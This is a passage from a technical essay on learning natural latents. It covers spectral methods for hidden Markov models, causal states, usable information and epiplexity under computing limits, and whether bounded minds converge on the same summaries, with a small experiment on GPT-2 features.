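Here k is the number of states, M lists each state's probability of producing each observation, and P is the table of pairs. σ is the k-th largest singular value, which approaches zero as one state's probabilities approach a mixture of the others'. Changing the coins' chances of heads from 90% and 10% to 51% and 49% raises the bound by a factor of about 10²². The bound is too pessimistic to use as an estimate, but the learner does need much more data. The covariance between two flips of the same coin falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, and the learner needs about six million pairs just to reduce the typical sampling error to 0.0001.

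The encrypted bit shows that a perfect natural latent can meet the conditions and still be impractical to learn with this method. Suppose the same bit is encrypted three times, and each value of the bit has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely ciphertexts. Mediation, redundancy and the rank condition all hold exactly, but σ(M) is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and the bound exceeds 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ trios. In practice, the learner would never see the same ciphertext twice. It could record averages of simpler features instead, but if the encryption is secure, any feature that is easy to compute has practically the same average for both values of the bit.

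With more states, the trios fill a three-dimensional array, or tensor, which the learner has to split into one simple piece per state. According to *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (2012), this is intractable in general but efficient for the tensors these models produce. If there are more states than dimensions in the observations, the problem is again NP-hard in general. In *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* (2014), Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin showed that a simple iterative method still recovers the pieces approximately if they are randomly drawn and the method starts from a suitable point.

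### Hidden states that change over time

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes randomly from step to step, and each observation depends only on the current state. Engineers have used these models to recognise speech, and biologists have used them to analyse genomes. Three observations in a row are three views of the middle state, because the past and the future are independent given the present state.

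Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, used this to learn a model with m states:

1. Count how often each observation, each pair and each trio occurs at the start of many sequences.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the table of pairs, and keep the m strongest patterns.
3. Use the trios to calculate a small matrix for each possible observation, which updates the model's internal state whenever that observation occurs.

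Multiplying these matrices in order gives the probability of any sequence. The method runs in polynomial time if every state has a positive chance of being the first and both the transition and observation matrices have rank m. A single observation does not have to reveal the state. The second step is closely related to canonical correlation analysis between past and future. If the process that generates the data is only close to a hidden Markov model, the predictions are less accurate, and how much less depends on how close it is.

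The algorithm's internal state is a linear transformation of the probabilities of the hidden states given the past, so it doesn't recover the hidden states themselves. Two learners could therefore use different coordinates for the same information, but a linear map would translate between them. Researchers have found similar representations inside neural networks.

The proof assumes many independent sequences, but an observer often has only one long history. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) extends the analysis to that case. Observations from a single history are not independent, though trios of observations depend less on each other the further apart they are.

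Without the rank condition, learning can be as hard as learning parity with noise. Mossel and Roch (2006) explain in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models* that four hidden states are enough to make it this hard. A hidden Markov model can generate the data from one of the panels of switches whose hidden wiring controls a lamp, if the master switch is left out. The model chooses the switch positions one at a time and keeps a running parity of the connected switches. Its four states are the combinations of the current switch's position and this parity. The last observation is the lamp, which the observer sometimes misreads.

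The transition matrices in this model have rank 2 instead of 4, because what happens next depends on the running parity but not on the last switch's position. If three or more switches are connected, any two or three observations look like unrelated coin flips, so the tables of pairs and triples contain no information that a spectral method can use. Mossel and Roch also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for models whose transition matrices' determinants are not too close to zero.

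Hsu and colleagues consider the hard cases remote from practical applications. Mossel and Roch disagree, pointing out that in many applications the number of possible states varies from step to step, which makes many determinants zero, so the hardness result may be more relevant there. A model with a zero determinant falls outside Mossel and Roch's guarantee, but it may still be easy to learn. Hsu and colleagues can sometimes restore the rank condition by treating several consecutive observations as one, which separates states that look the same now but lead to different futures.

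### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded in 1989, groups pasts by the predictions they support, without assuming a hidden variable. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal state is therefore the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future. The Telephone Theorem groups messages in the same way, by what they imply about the original.

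A causal state can be a perfect summary for prediction without being close to a natural latent. Suppose a source prints 0s and 1s. After a 0 it always prints a 1, and after a 1 it prints either digit with equal probability. It has two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. The state mediates between past and future, and the past determines it, but the future often doesn't. If the next digit is a 1, both states are equally likely, and later digits don't help distinguish them. That happens two-thirds of the time, so the redundancy error for the future is 0.67 bits.

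Cosma Shalizi and Kristina Klinkner developed an algorithm, Causal State Splitting Reconstruction, that finds these states from data. It starts with a single state, which in this example gives a 1 probability two-thirds. It then looks at pasts of length one and finds that the digit after a 0 is always 1, while the digit after a 1 is 1 only half the time, so it splits the state in two. Pasts of length two lead to no further split, because only the last digit affects the prediction. The algorithm continues up to a chosen maximum length, then splits states further if necessary, so that the current state and the next digit always determine the next state.

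With enough data, the algorithm finds the right states if there are finitely many of them and the maximum length of the pasts is large enough. Its running time grows linearly with the amount of data but exponentially with the length of the pasts. There are about a million possible pasts of 20 binary digits, and each must occur often enough for the algorithm to estimate what follows it. A panel of 100 switches would need pasts of length 100.

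A hidden Markov model with only two hidden states can also have infinitely many causal states, because each past may give a slightly different probability for each hidden state. A spectral method can store these probabilities as a single number, so it handles this case much better than an algorithm that needs a separate state for every value.

### Which physical systems qualify?

Evolution is one of the better real examples. The hidden variable is the letter at some position in an extinct ancestor's DNA, and the views are the letters at the same position in three living species. If the species evolved separately after their lineages split, their letters are independent given the ancestor's. The rank condition holds as long as mutation hasn't completely erased the connection between the ancestor's letter and theirs, and each position in the DNA is another sample. Mossel and Roch acknowledge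 that treating positions as independent and equally prone to mutation is a simplification. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) lists evolutionary trees among the models that three-view methods cover, along with hidden Markov models and some kinds of grammar.

A gas near equilibrium also comes close, and a learner can use any number of its distant chunks. But the rank condition depends on what the learner records. Velocities alone fail it, because they average zero at every temperature in a gas at rest. When averages coincide, Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade suggest adding products of pairs of measurements, which here include the squared velocities. A hundred measurements have 5,050 such products, counting squares, but a learner that needed products of ten measurements at a time would have about 43 trillion.

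Physics gives some reason to expect the simpler case. Energy and the other familiar conserved quantities are sums of local contributions, so averages of simple local measurements usually reveal them. Such averages don't reveal the parity of 100 switches. This argument is weaker for text or computer code, where the meaning of a passage can depend on a combination of many distant symbols.

The learner also needs examples in which the hidden variable takes different values. A sealed box at a constant temperature provides many chunks but only one temperature, however long the learner watches it. The learner can get variation by moving between warm and cold rooms or by heating the box.

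The number of states is a more serious obstacle. The three-view guarantees are polynomial in k, but when a summary has several components, k is the product of their numbers of states. Twenty quantities with ten distinguishable values each have 10²⁰ joint states, so even a method whose data or computing requirements grow only in proportion to k is impractical. Learning a summary in Wentworth's linear-Gaussian networks avoids this problem because it requires only covariances. In other systems, a learner would have to discover that the twenty quantities vary separately, or find views that each depend on only a few of them.

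Images rarely fit any of these models neatly, and engineers usually train a network instead. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) trained a system that compresses images for several computer-vision tasks. Its three channels separate information the tasks share from details only one task needs. The shared channel's role is similar to a mediator's, but its contents depend on which tasks the engineers choose.

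## Can the theorems be restated for observers with limited computing power?

In Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message is as informative as the original, because the theory doesn't account for computing time. Jenner and colleagues thought the programme's results might mostly carry over to a version of the theory that includes computing limits, but that this could well take significant extra work and important changes. Nobody appears to have published such a version of the theorems. But much of the central result still holds under an extra assumption about what observers can do with their latents.

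### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use. V might contain all linear formulas, for example, or all programs that run in polynomial time. Each predictor f takes some side information x and returns probabilities for the possible values of Y. The observer's uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set:

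H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the same minimum without any side information, and the V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The observer must always be free to ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every function, it equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X is two fair coin flips, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The mutual information is 1 bit, because X determines Y. But an observer who can use only logistic regression, which adds up a separate score for each flip, can do no better than a 50–50 prediction, so the V-information is zero. If a helper computes whether the flips differ and tells the observer, the V-information rises to 1 bit.

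Processing can create usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. The inequality still holds for processing that the observer could have done unaided, but not for processing that needs a key or computing time the observer lacks. The proof of the Telephone Theorem depends on the inequality, but usable information can increase along a chain, for example if one player encrypts the message and a later player decrypts it.

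V-information also depends on direction. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the input of a one-way function provides much more V-information about the output than the output provides about the input.

In return, V-information is much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. For linear predictors with small weights, and X and Y scaled to a length of at most 1, their bound implies that a million examples are enough to estimate V-information to within 0.05 bits with 90% confidence, however many dimensions X and Y have.

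### Structure and leftover randomness

V-information is about how well an observer can predict, but a summary is something the observer has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as a measure of what an observer with limited computing time can learn from data.

Imagine sending someone a dataset X in as few bits as possible. You first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, then a code that uses those probabilities to pick out the actual one. The program takes |P| bits and the code takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits on average. Within a time limit T, the program must be able both to calculate the probability of any dataset and to draw random samples. If P* is the program that makes the total shortest, then

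S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, or structure, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, or leftover randomness.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. A million coin flips have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The same is true of a million bits from a secure pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but nearly all of its million bits look random to an efficient observer.

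Finzi and colleagues could prove much less about how large epiplexity can get. If one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. For a million bits of data, that lower bound is on the order of 20 bits.

They also criticise V-information for limiting the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find it. Their own estimates include training time, but their formal definition has a similar gap, because P* is the best of all fast programs, including those that nobody could find. In the example where a coin flip is encrypted twice, a program with the private key written into it saves one bit per pair of ciphertexts, so with enough pairs the key counts as learnable structure.

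### Estimating epiplexity from training curves

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If a network's loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens (the short chunks into which the data are divided), the estimate is a million bits. Random data leave the curve flat, and very simple data make it drop almost at once, so both give a small area.

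The more rigorous estimate trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the KL divergence between the two at each step. This takes two to ten times as long as the simpler estimate, which is typically several times larger but usually ranks datasets in a similar order.

One experiment used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of on–off cells. Each cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules, so any rule takes just eight bits to specify. The networks had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates:

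| Rule | Training curve | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

In another experiment, the network saw all but h of 32 starting cells and had to predict the result of four updates under rule 30. Generating the data only requires applying the rule, but the network also had to infer the hidden cells. The training it needed grew exponentially with h. The estimated epiplexity was higher with a few cells hidden than with none. Predicting data can thus require structure that the process generating them does not contain.

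The order of the data also matters. Chess games written as the final position followed by the moves had higher epiplexity than the same games with the moves first. Networks trained on this harder order later solved chess puzzles about as well as networks trained on the other order, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

Finzi and colleagues also compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, most of it unpredictable detail in the pixels.

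Epiplexity measures the amount of structure but doesn't identify it. Two networks could each absorb a million bits from the same data and learn different things, so the measure can't replace the conditions for a natural latent. Finzi and colleagues mention a version of sufficient statistics that accounts for limits on computing power, but only as possible future work.

### Why a limited observer needs gliders

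The Game of Life shows how a limit on computing can make an abstraction useful. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer with unlimited time doesn't need the concept, because they can compute the exact future of any known board by applying the game's rule repeatedly. An observer with limited time can use it to predict that a lone glider will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal after 4,000 steps, without updating any cells. The shortcut saves time but needs a longer program, which has to include the common patterns, their speeds and what happens when they collide.

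Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this trade-off, comparing two observers, one with much less time than the other. Both observers need programs of about the same length to predict a single step. To predict many steps, the observer with less time needs a longer program, and the difference grows without limit as the board gets larger. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the gliders.

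Their evidence comes from rule 54, which also produces gliders. They compared a network that predicted the final state directly with one that could work through the intermediate states. At low computing budgets the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity at first rose with more computing. Above a certain budget the step-by-step network suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to simulate the rule, and both the length of the total description and the epiplexity fell sharply.

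Finzi and colleagues think such a reversal is uncommon. Simulating the physics behind a photograph or a news story would take far more computing power than any real observer has, so they expect observers with more computing power to find more structure in natural data.

### Where the proof breaks

The programme's central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant quantity. For observers with limited computing power, "determines" has to mean that an efficient program can compute the redundant quantity from the mediator. With only that change, the theorem is false if one-way permutations exist.

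Suppose two noticeboards show the same long random number in plain digits, each surrounded by its own unrelated notices. Alice's latent is the number, and Bob's is the number scrambled by a one-way permutation. Both latents mediate exactly, and anyone can compute either from a single noticeboard, so both are natural even if redundancy requires efficient computation. Alice can compute Bob's latent by scrambling hers, but Bob can't in practice compute hers from his. The theorem therefore fails when one latent has to be efficiently computable from the other, and so does the result that natural latents are unique up to relabelling.

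Most of the exact proof for two parts still works for observers with limited computing power. It starts from the functions f₁ and f₂ that compute Alice's latent R from each part, and a bounded version can require these to be efficient. The middle steps show that each value of Bob's latent Λ allows only one value of R. They depend only on probabilities, so they hold however hard the functions are to compute. The last step still shows that R is a function of Λ, but it doesn't provide a fast way to compute that function, which might be a table with a separate entry for every value of Λ.

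The proof for approximate latents fails earlier. Its first inequality, H(R|Λ) ≤ I(R;X₁|Λ) + ε₁, has a counterpart for V-information, because an observer who knows both Λ and X₁ can ignore Λ. The second, I(R;X₁|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₂, relies on the chain rule, which implies that the total uncertainty about a pair is the same whichever member is learned first: H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

Finzi and colleagues proved that this equality fails for time-bounded entropy if one-way permutations exist. If X is a random n-bit string and Y is the result of applying such a permutation to X, the total is larger when Y comes first, by an amount that grows faster than log n. A more familiar example is two large primes and their product. An observer who sees the primes first can easily compute the product, but one who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes.

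Wentworth and Lorell's diagrammatic proof for any number of parts also relies on the chain rule. Its rules split a KL divergence into one term per variable, taking the variables in whichever order is convenient.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a post from the programme, restates the theorem in terms of programs instead of probabilities. In its example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks a bartender for another of the same kind. The customer and bartender are idealised reasoners who look for the shortest program that reproduces what they have seen. If each has found a natural latent for the same set of drinks, a short program converts one latent into the other. The two don't have to agree on a probability distribution.

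It is no closer to a theorem for observers with limited computing power, because a short program can run for any length of time and no general method can find the shortest one. The proof also applies the chain rule in both orders and equates the results, a step that fails under a time limit. In a review beneath the post, a reader wondered whether the results would carry over to efficiently computable counterparts of program length that he or she had invented but not yet published.

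### What a bounded theorem would have to assume

The last step of the exact proof works for a bounded Bob if he can use his latent to generate data. Suppose he has a fast program G that takes a value of Λ and samples X₂ from its conditional distribution given that value. He replaces the real X₂ with this sample and runs Alice's program f₂ on the sample. Because Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, the real X₁ and the sample have the same joint distribution as the real X₁ and X₂. If f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) agree 99% of the time, then so do f₁(X₁) and f₂(G(Λ)). Bob can therefore compute Alice's latent from his own with 99% accuracy, and the argument doesn't use the chain rule.

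In the example of Carol's coin, suppose Bob's latent is the coin's bias and Alice's is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Bob simulates 1,000 flips with that bias and records which side came up more often. Two real batches of 1,000 flips have the same majority side about 98% of the time, so his simulated batch matches Alice's latent just as often.

Mediation doesn't have to be exact either. It is enough that no efficient test can distinguish the real data from data with the replacement, because checking whether f₁ and f₂ agree is itself an efficient test. A bounded theorem therefore needs three conditions:

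- Alice can efficiently read her latent from either part.
- Bob can efficiently generate a part from his latent.
- Given Bob's latent, the parts look independent to every efficient test.

Only the condition on Bob is new. It excludes the Bob who scrambled the number on the noticeboards, because he would have to unscramble it to generate a noticeboard. Finzi and colleagues' definition similarly requires every program to be able to draw samples. This requirement is reasonable for a mind that uses its concepts to imagine or simulate things, but less so for one that only recognises them. An image classifier, for example, can label a photograph of a dog without being able to generate one.

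Bob also needs a copy of Alice's program f₂, which in the encrypted coin flip contains her private key. A translation takes as long as one run of Bob's generator plus one run of Alice's program, which is still polynomial time if both are, but may exceed a fixed limit on the number of steps.

The converse theorem becomes weaker, because it relies on Bob's freedom to use a copy of one part as his latent. He can't always do this if he must generate both parts. If two screens show a secret number scrambled in two unrelated ways, a copy of the first screen doesn't help him generate the second. He can always copy both parts, but that only means Alice must be able to compute her latent from the two together. So natural latents may not be the only ones with a guaranteed translation between bounded observers.

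### Do natural latents still belong to the world?

The kind of independence that mediation requires determines whether natural latents depend on the observer's computing budget. If the parts must actually be independent given the latent, then the latent depends only on the world, and the budget affects only who can read it. The encrypted coin flip is then a natural latent for everyone, even though hardly anyone can use it.

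If the parts only have to look independent to the observer, the latent can change with the observer's computing budget. To an observer without the private key, the two ciphertexts look unrelated, so an empty summary is enough. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as observer-relative, and natural latents defined this way would be too.

If we require real independence, even temperature can fail the test. When a gas that starts in the left half of a box spreads out, the motion of its N idealised molecules doesn't change the entropy of the full description. That entropy stays about N bits below that of a gas in equilibrium, one bit for each molecule. If each half of the box now looks on its own like a gas in equilibrium, the missing N bits must consist of correlations between the two halves.

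Knowing the temperature removes almost none of this shared information, so the mediation error for a litre of air would be more than 10²² bits. Temperature is still an excellent mediator for real observers, who can't measure the molecules precisely enough, or compute enough, to detect those relations. Temperature is the standard example of a natural abstraction, and in this case its status as one depends on the observer's limits.

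Once an observer's limits are fixed, whether a latent such as temperature qualifies is still a fact about the world, and observers can get it wrong. Whether observers with different limits converge on the same latent depends on how much the limits can vary before the latent changes. Temperature qualifies over an enormous range of limits, because no feasible instrument or computer comes close to recovering the hidden relations. A glider on a small board qualifies over a narrower range, because it stops being useful once an observer can simulate every cell.

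The experiments with epiplexity leave open whether a larger computing budget adds to an observer's summaries or replaces them. The structure an observer finds usually grows with its computing power, but a larger summary need not contain the smaller one. With rule 54, the sudden fall in epiplexity suggests that the stronger network no longer needed the gliders, although a description length can't show what a network represents. An observer that simulates every cell could work out where the gliders are but wouldn't need to, so a researcher who looked for gliders inside it might not find any.

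## Do limits on a mind push it towards the same summaries?

A mind with limited memory and time has to leave things out. If there are only a few good ways to do that, the limits could lead different minds to the same summaries. An observer with unlimited memory could keep a complete copy of everything it sees, and two such observers might have no summary in common.

### The best a limited mind can do

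In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of rational choice require more calculation than people can do. Someone looking for a flat can't compare every flat in the city, so they can reasonably take the first one that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing. His view, known as bounded rationality, isn't enough alone to predict what a mind will do, because many shortcuts may be good enough.

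AI researchers later proposed a stricter standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this standard to people. They start from assumptions about people's goals, surroundings and mental limits, derive the best strategy under those limits, and use it as a model of how people think.

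Lieder and Griffiths think this standard picks out a unique way to think. That would help the case for convergence, but the way is unique only for a given goal, environment and set of limits, and two minds can differ in all three.

### A narrow channel

The programme's intuitive case for convergence relies on one limit, bandwidth. A system that predicts one part from another through a narrow channel should carry the natural latent and little else. Wentworth and Lorell don't prove this, but a simple version has a short proof. Suppose a system observes X₁, stores a message M of at most B bits, and predicts X₂ from M alone.

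1. If M allows predictions as good as X₁ itself would, then X₁ has nothing to add about X₂ once M is known. M is therefore a mediator.
2. A natural latent Λ is a function of every mediator, so M determines Λ.
3. Λ takes up H(Λ) of the available bits, which leaves at most B − H(Λ) bits for anything else.

If B equals H(Λ), M can only be a relabelling of Λ. In the card game where Alice and Bob get cards of the same suit, Alice's card is one of 26, so recording it takes 4.7 bits. If she can keep only one bit and wants to predict Bob's card as well as possible, she has to keep the suit.

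The proof also allows for errors. Let δ = I(X₁;X₂|M) be the predictive information that M misses, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the latent's redundancy errors. Then M lacks at most δ + ε₁ + ε₂ bits of Λ, and contains at most B − H(Λ) + δ + ε₁ + ε₂ bits of anything else.

To turn this into a theorem about minds, someone would have to show that evolution or training produces systems that meet the proof's assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that the system predicts almost perfectly. For example, if someone encrypts a coin flip twice, a system without the private key can't use the bit that the ciphertexts share, however wide its channel is.

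The channel also has to be about the right width. If M has ten spare bits, it can fill them with irrelevant detail, and two minds could fill them differently. A small penalty for every stored bit would discourage this better than a fixed limit. The two minds' narrow channels also have to lie between the same parts of the world. A system that predicts the right half of a picture from the left may keep a different latent from one that predicts the next frame of a film. Even when two minds keep the same latent, they may encode it so differently that neither can efficiently translate the other's version.

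Wentworth and Lorell also argue from robustness. They expect a system whose reasoning has to survive the loss of any single input to track natural latents. Anything a system can work out from either of two inputs alone is a function of their natural latent, so this requirement excludes irrelevant detail. But the system could meet it by tracking only part of the latent, such as whether a gas is above 50°C. It has to track the rest only if it must also predict accurately.

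### When the budget is too small

If the channel is narrower than the latent, no message can hold all of it, and the best choice of what to keep depends on which mistakes matter most. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a theory of bounded rationality in which an agent pays for the information it uses. If W is the state of the world and A is the agent's action, the agent chooses the probability of each action in each state, p(a|w), to maximise

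E[U(W,A)] − (1/β) I(W;A).

U(w,a) is the value to the agent of taking action a in state w, and 1/β is the penalty subtracted for each bit of information the agent uses about the state. The best policy makes p(a|w) proportional to p(a) × 2^(βU(w,a)), where p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall. When the penalty is very large, the agent behaves the same way in every state. As the penalty shrinks, the agent distinguishes more states. In 2015 Tim Genewein, Braun and colleagues used this theory to explain abstraction. In their account, an agent treats two situations alike when telling them apart would add less value than the penalty for the extra information.

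For example, suppose that a weather station at either end of a valley shows whether there is frost and whether the wind is strong. Each happens on half of all days, independently of the other. The two facts together are a natural latent of two bits. A gardener and a sailor both have to guess both facts. The gardener scores three points for a correct guess about frost and one for a correct guess about wind, and the sailor's points are the other way round. If a bit costs 0.61 points, each of them buys one bit in total:

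| | Gardener | Sailor |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about frost | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bits about wind | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Correct about frost | 97% | 76% |
| Correct about wind | 76% | 97% |

If their errors are independent, the two summaries share only 0.35 bits. The gardener averages 3.66 points with their own summary and would average 3.24 with the sailor's. When the penalty per bit is a third as large, each keeps 1.8 bits, of which they share 1.6. Goals therefore matter most when the budget is well below the size of the latent, and less as the budget approaches that size.

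Wentworth replies to this kind of objection that goals only determine which abstractions a mind picks from a fixed list. People on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow, but on this view nobody has a concept that is only slightly different from snow. This is plausible for snow but less so for a quantity like temperature. A gardener who could record only one bit would record whether it is below 0°C, while a baker might record whether the oven has reached 180°C. Any other threshold would suit somebody, so the possible one-bit summaries form a continuum.

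### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, limits how much a mind has to read to answer a question, but not how much it stores. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, compares this to memory management. If information is well organised, a mind can answer most questions by retrieving a few small pieces, much as a reader can tell that a number is negative from its minus sign.

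Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic ("cat" or "dog", "hammer" or "saw"). The data contain four bits: one for the topic and one for each word. A representation is a set of notes, each labelled with the words it concerns, and the notes for a word must be enough to reconstruct it. To answer a question about some of the words, a reader has to read every note that concerns any of them. Here is the cost in bits of three ways to organise the notes:

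| Question | Each word stored whole | Topic stored separately | Everything in one note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three words | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Storing the topic separately means that every question takes the fewest possible bits to answer, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. If the topic note were labelled as being about only words 2 and 3, the note for word 1 would have to repeat the topic, and a question about words 1 and 2 would take four bits to answer.

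Eisenstat proved that any note in a perfect condensation, together with all the notes that concern the same words and more, contains exactly the same information as the matching collection in any other perfect condensation of the same data. Gillen and Chiang's *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, with one note shared by all the parts and a private note for each part. Perfect condensation also requires something like redundancy, because each observation must by itself reveal every note that concerns it. For example, the word "cat" reveals that the topic is animals.

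Condensation goes further than natural latents by dividing a summary into separate concepts, but only according to which observations depend on them. It still puts a spinning gear's speed and temperature in a single note, because every patch of the gear reveals both. It can separate them only if some other observation depends on one and not the other.

Real data rarely allow perfect condensation. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, a talk from September 2026, Eisenstat presented a theorem that two sets of latents still approximately match under some information-theoretic conditions. Eisenstat's post *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes the kinds of match to expect. Latents that concern sufficiently different sets of observations should pair off one to one. Otherwise, it may take a few of one mind's latents to determine one of the other's. For example, two observers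 might summarise a random walk by recording its position at different moments. The recorded positions won't pair off, but a few of one observer's give a good idea of any one of the other's. Eisenstat thinks visual scenes may pose a similar problem, because the overall shape of a tree is hard to separate from the shapes of its larger branches.

Unlike epiplexity, which includes a time limit, condensation counts only the bits a mind reads and lets it take any amount of time to work out an answer from them. Kirchner points out that the 2025 paper gives no algorithm for finding a good representation, and that the number of possible labels roughly doubles with each extra word. Three words allow seven labels, while 50 allow about 10¹⁵. Two encryptions of the same coin flip have a perfect condensation, which puts the flip in a shared note and the rest of each ciphertext in its own note, but nobody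 without the private key can write the shared note.

The result also depends on some questions covering several things at once. If every question were about a single word, storing each word whole would be at least as efficient as separating out the topic. A mind's goals affect the choice of arrangement only when no single arrangement is best for every question, because the best compromise then depends on which questions come up most.

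Kirchner tried the score on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each prompt was five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and the model usually continued with the second word. This requires recognising the repeated word, which was one of 50 possible words. Kirchner summarised the model's internal activity at that point with four yes-or-no features, using two standard methods. A sparse autoencoder, which finds features that are rarely active, mostly picked out single words such as "gym", each covering about 2% of prompts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave features that each covered about 20%, and these scored better.

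Four single words provide only about 0.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word, whereas four broad features could provide up to 2.9. The two methods had the same data and the same budget but kept different summaries. Kirchner hasn't yet tested the theorem's main prediction, that two representations with good scores will agree.

### Children who learn words

Children seem to show that limited minds can find natural abstractions. The programme's argument about word learning implies that children already have a short list of possible meanings when they hear a new word. If a child's brain can find these meanings with limited energy and only a few years of experience, the problem can't be intractable for every limited learner.

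A rough calculation shows how a child could learn a word's meaning from a few examples. Suppose the child already has 10,000 candidate meanings, and each scene contains about 100 of them at random. Hearing an unknown word in one scene reduces the list to about 100. A second scene leaves the right meaning and, on average, about one wrong one, which a third scene nearly always removes. Getting the original 10,000 candidates is the difficult part.

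Evolution probably explains much of why children learn concepts so quickly. Natural selection shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before any child learned a word, so a child's quick success doesn't show that a learner could find the same concepts from scratch. People also inherit similar brains, which is another reason they agree on concepts. But evolution can't have supplied every concept directly. Children learn "car" about as easily as "dog", and cars are too recent to have shaped the brain's evolution. Whatever people inherit must be general enough to pick out new kinds of object.

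The programme's arithmetic about labelled examples is also weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it first appears. It counts every possible yes-or-no rule for one-megabyte images, but no finite brain or computer could represent most of those rules. A network with a trillion parameters of 64 bits each can represent at most 2^(6.4 × 10¹³) rules, and choosing among them would take no more than about 64 trillion well-chosen labels. The network's limited size therefore excludes most of the possible rules, whatever concepts it uses. The drop from 64 trillion labels to about five still needs explaining. Inherited structure and the enormous number of unlabelled scenes that a toddler sees must each explain part of it.

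Word learning also involves a selection effect, because everyday words are ones that earlier generations of children managed to learn, and words too hard for them would have dropped out of use. Word learning is therefore good evidence that limited minds can find some useful summaries, but poor evidence about what share of useful summaries they can find.

Some of the summaries used in science were hard to find. Even temperature took a long time to define clearly. People have always felt hot and cold, but it was only in the eighteenth century, with the help of thermometers, that the chemist Joseph Black clearly distinguished temperature from the amount of heat.

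### Finding the best limited mind

A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one must be the best. But evolution or training may not be able to find it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, include resource rationality among three theories that try to make thinking tractable by shifting part of the work elsewhere. If evolution has to select the mind's strategies, that search may itself be intractable.

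*Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) illustrates the size of the search with an "adaptive toolbox", a set of simple rules for choosing actions. Ten events may or may not happen, which makes 1,024 possible situations, and the creature can choose among 50 actions. A small toolbox checks 12 cues and contains nine actions, so there are about 10²⁷ possible toolboxes. Only five of the cues and three of the actions need to be right for the creature to act correctly in half of all situations. That reduces the search to about 10¹⁰ combinations, but the number rises steeply if each cue is true only a tenth of the time.

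The same figures count against convergence. Once those five cues and three actions are right, the other seven cues and six actions can be anything, so about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ different toolboxes are good enough. Limits favour a single answer only if something keeps pushing minds towards the best one. If evolution or training stops at "good enough", two minds under the same limits can end up with very different rules.

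Van Rooij warns that it often doesn't help to assume that minds only approximate the best answer, because even finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard in general. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues also examined five interpretations of the claim that minds merely behave "as if" they were optimising, and concluded that none of them avoids the problem.

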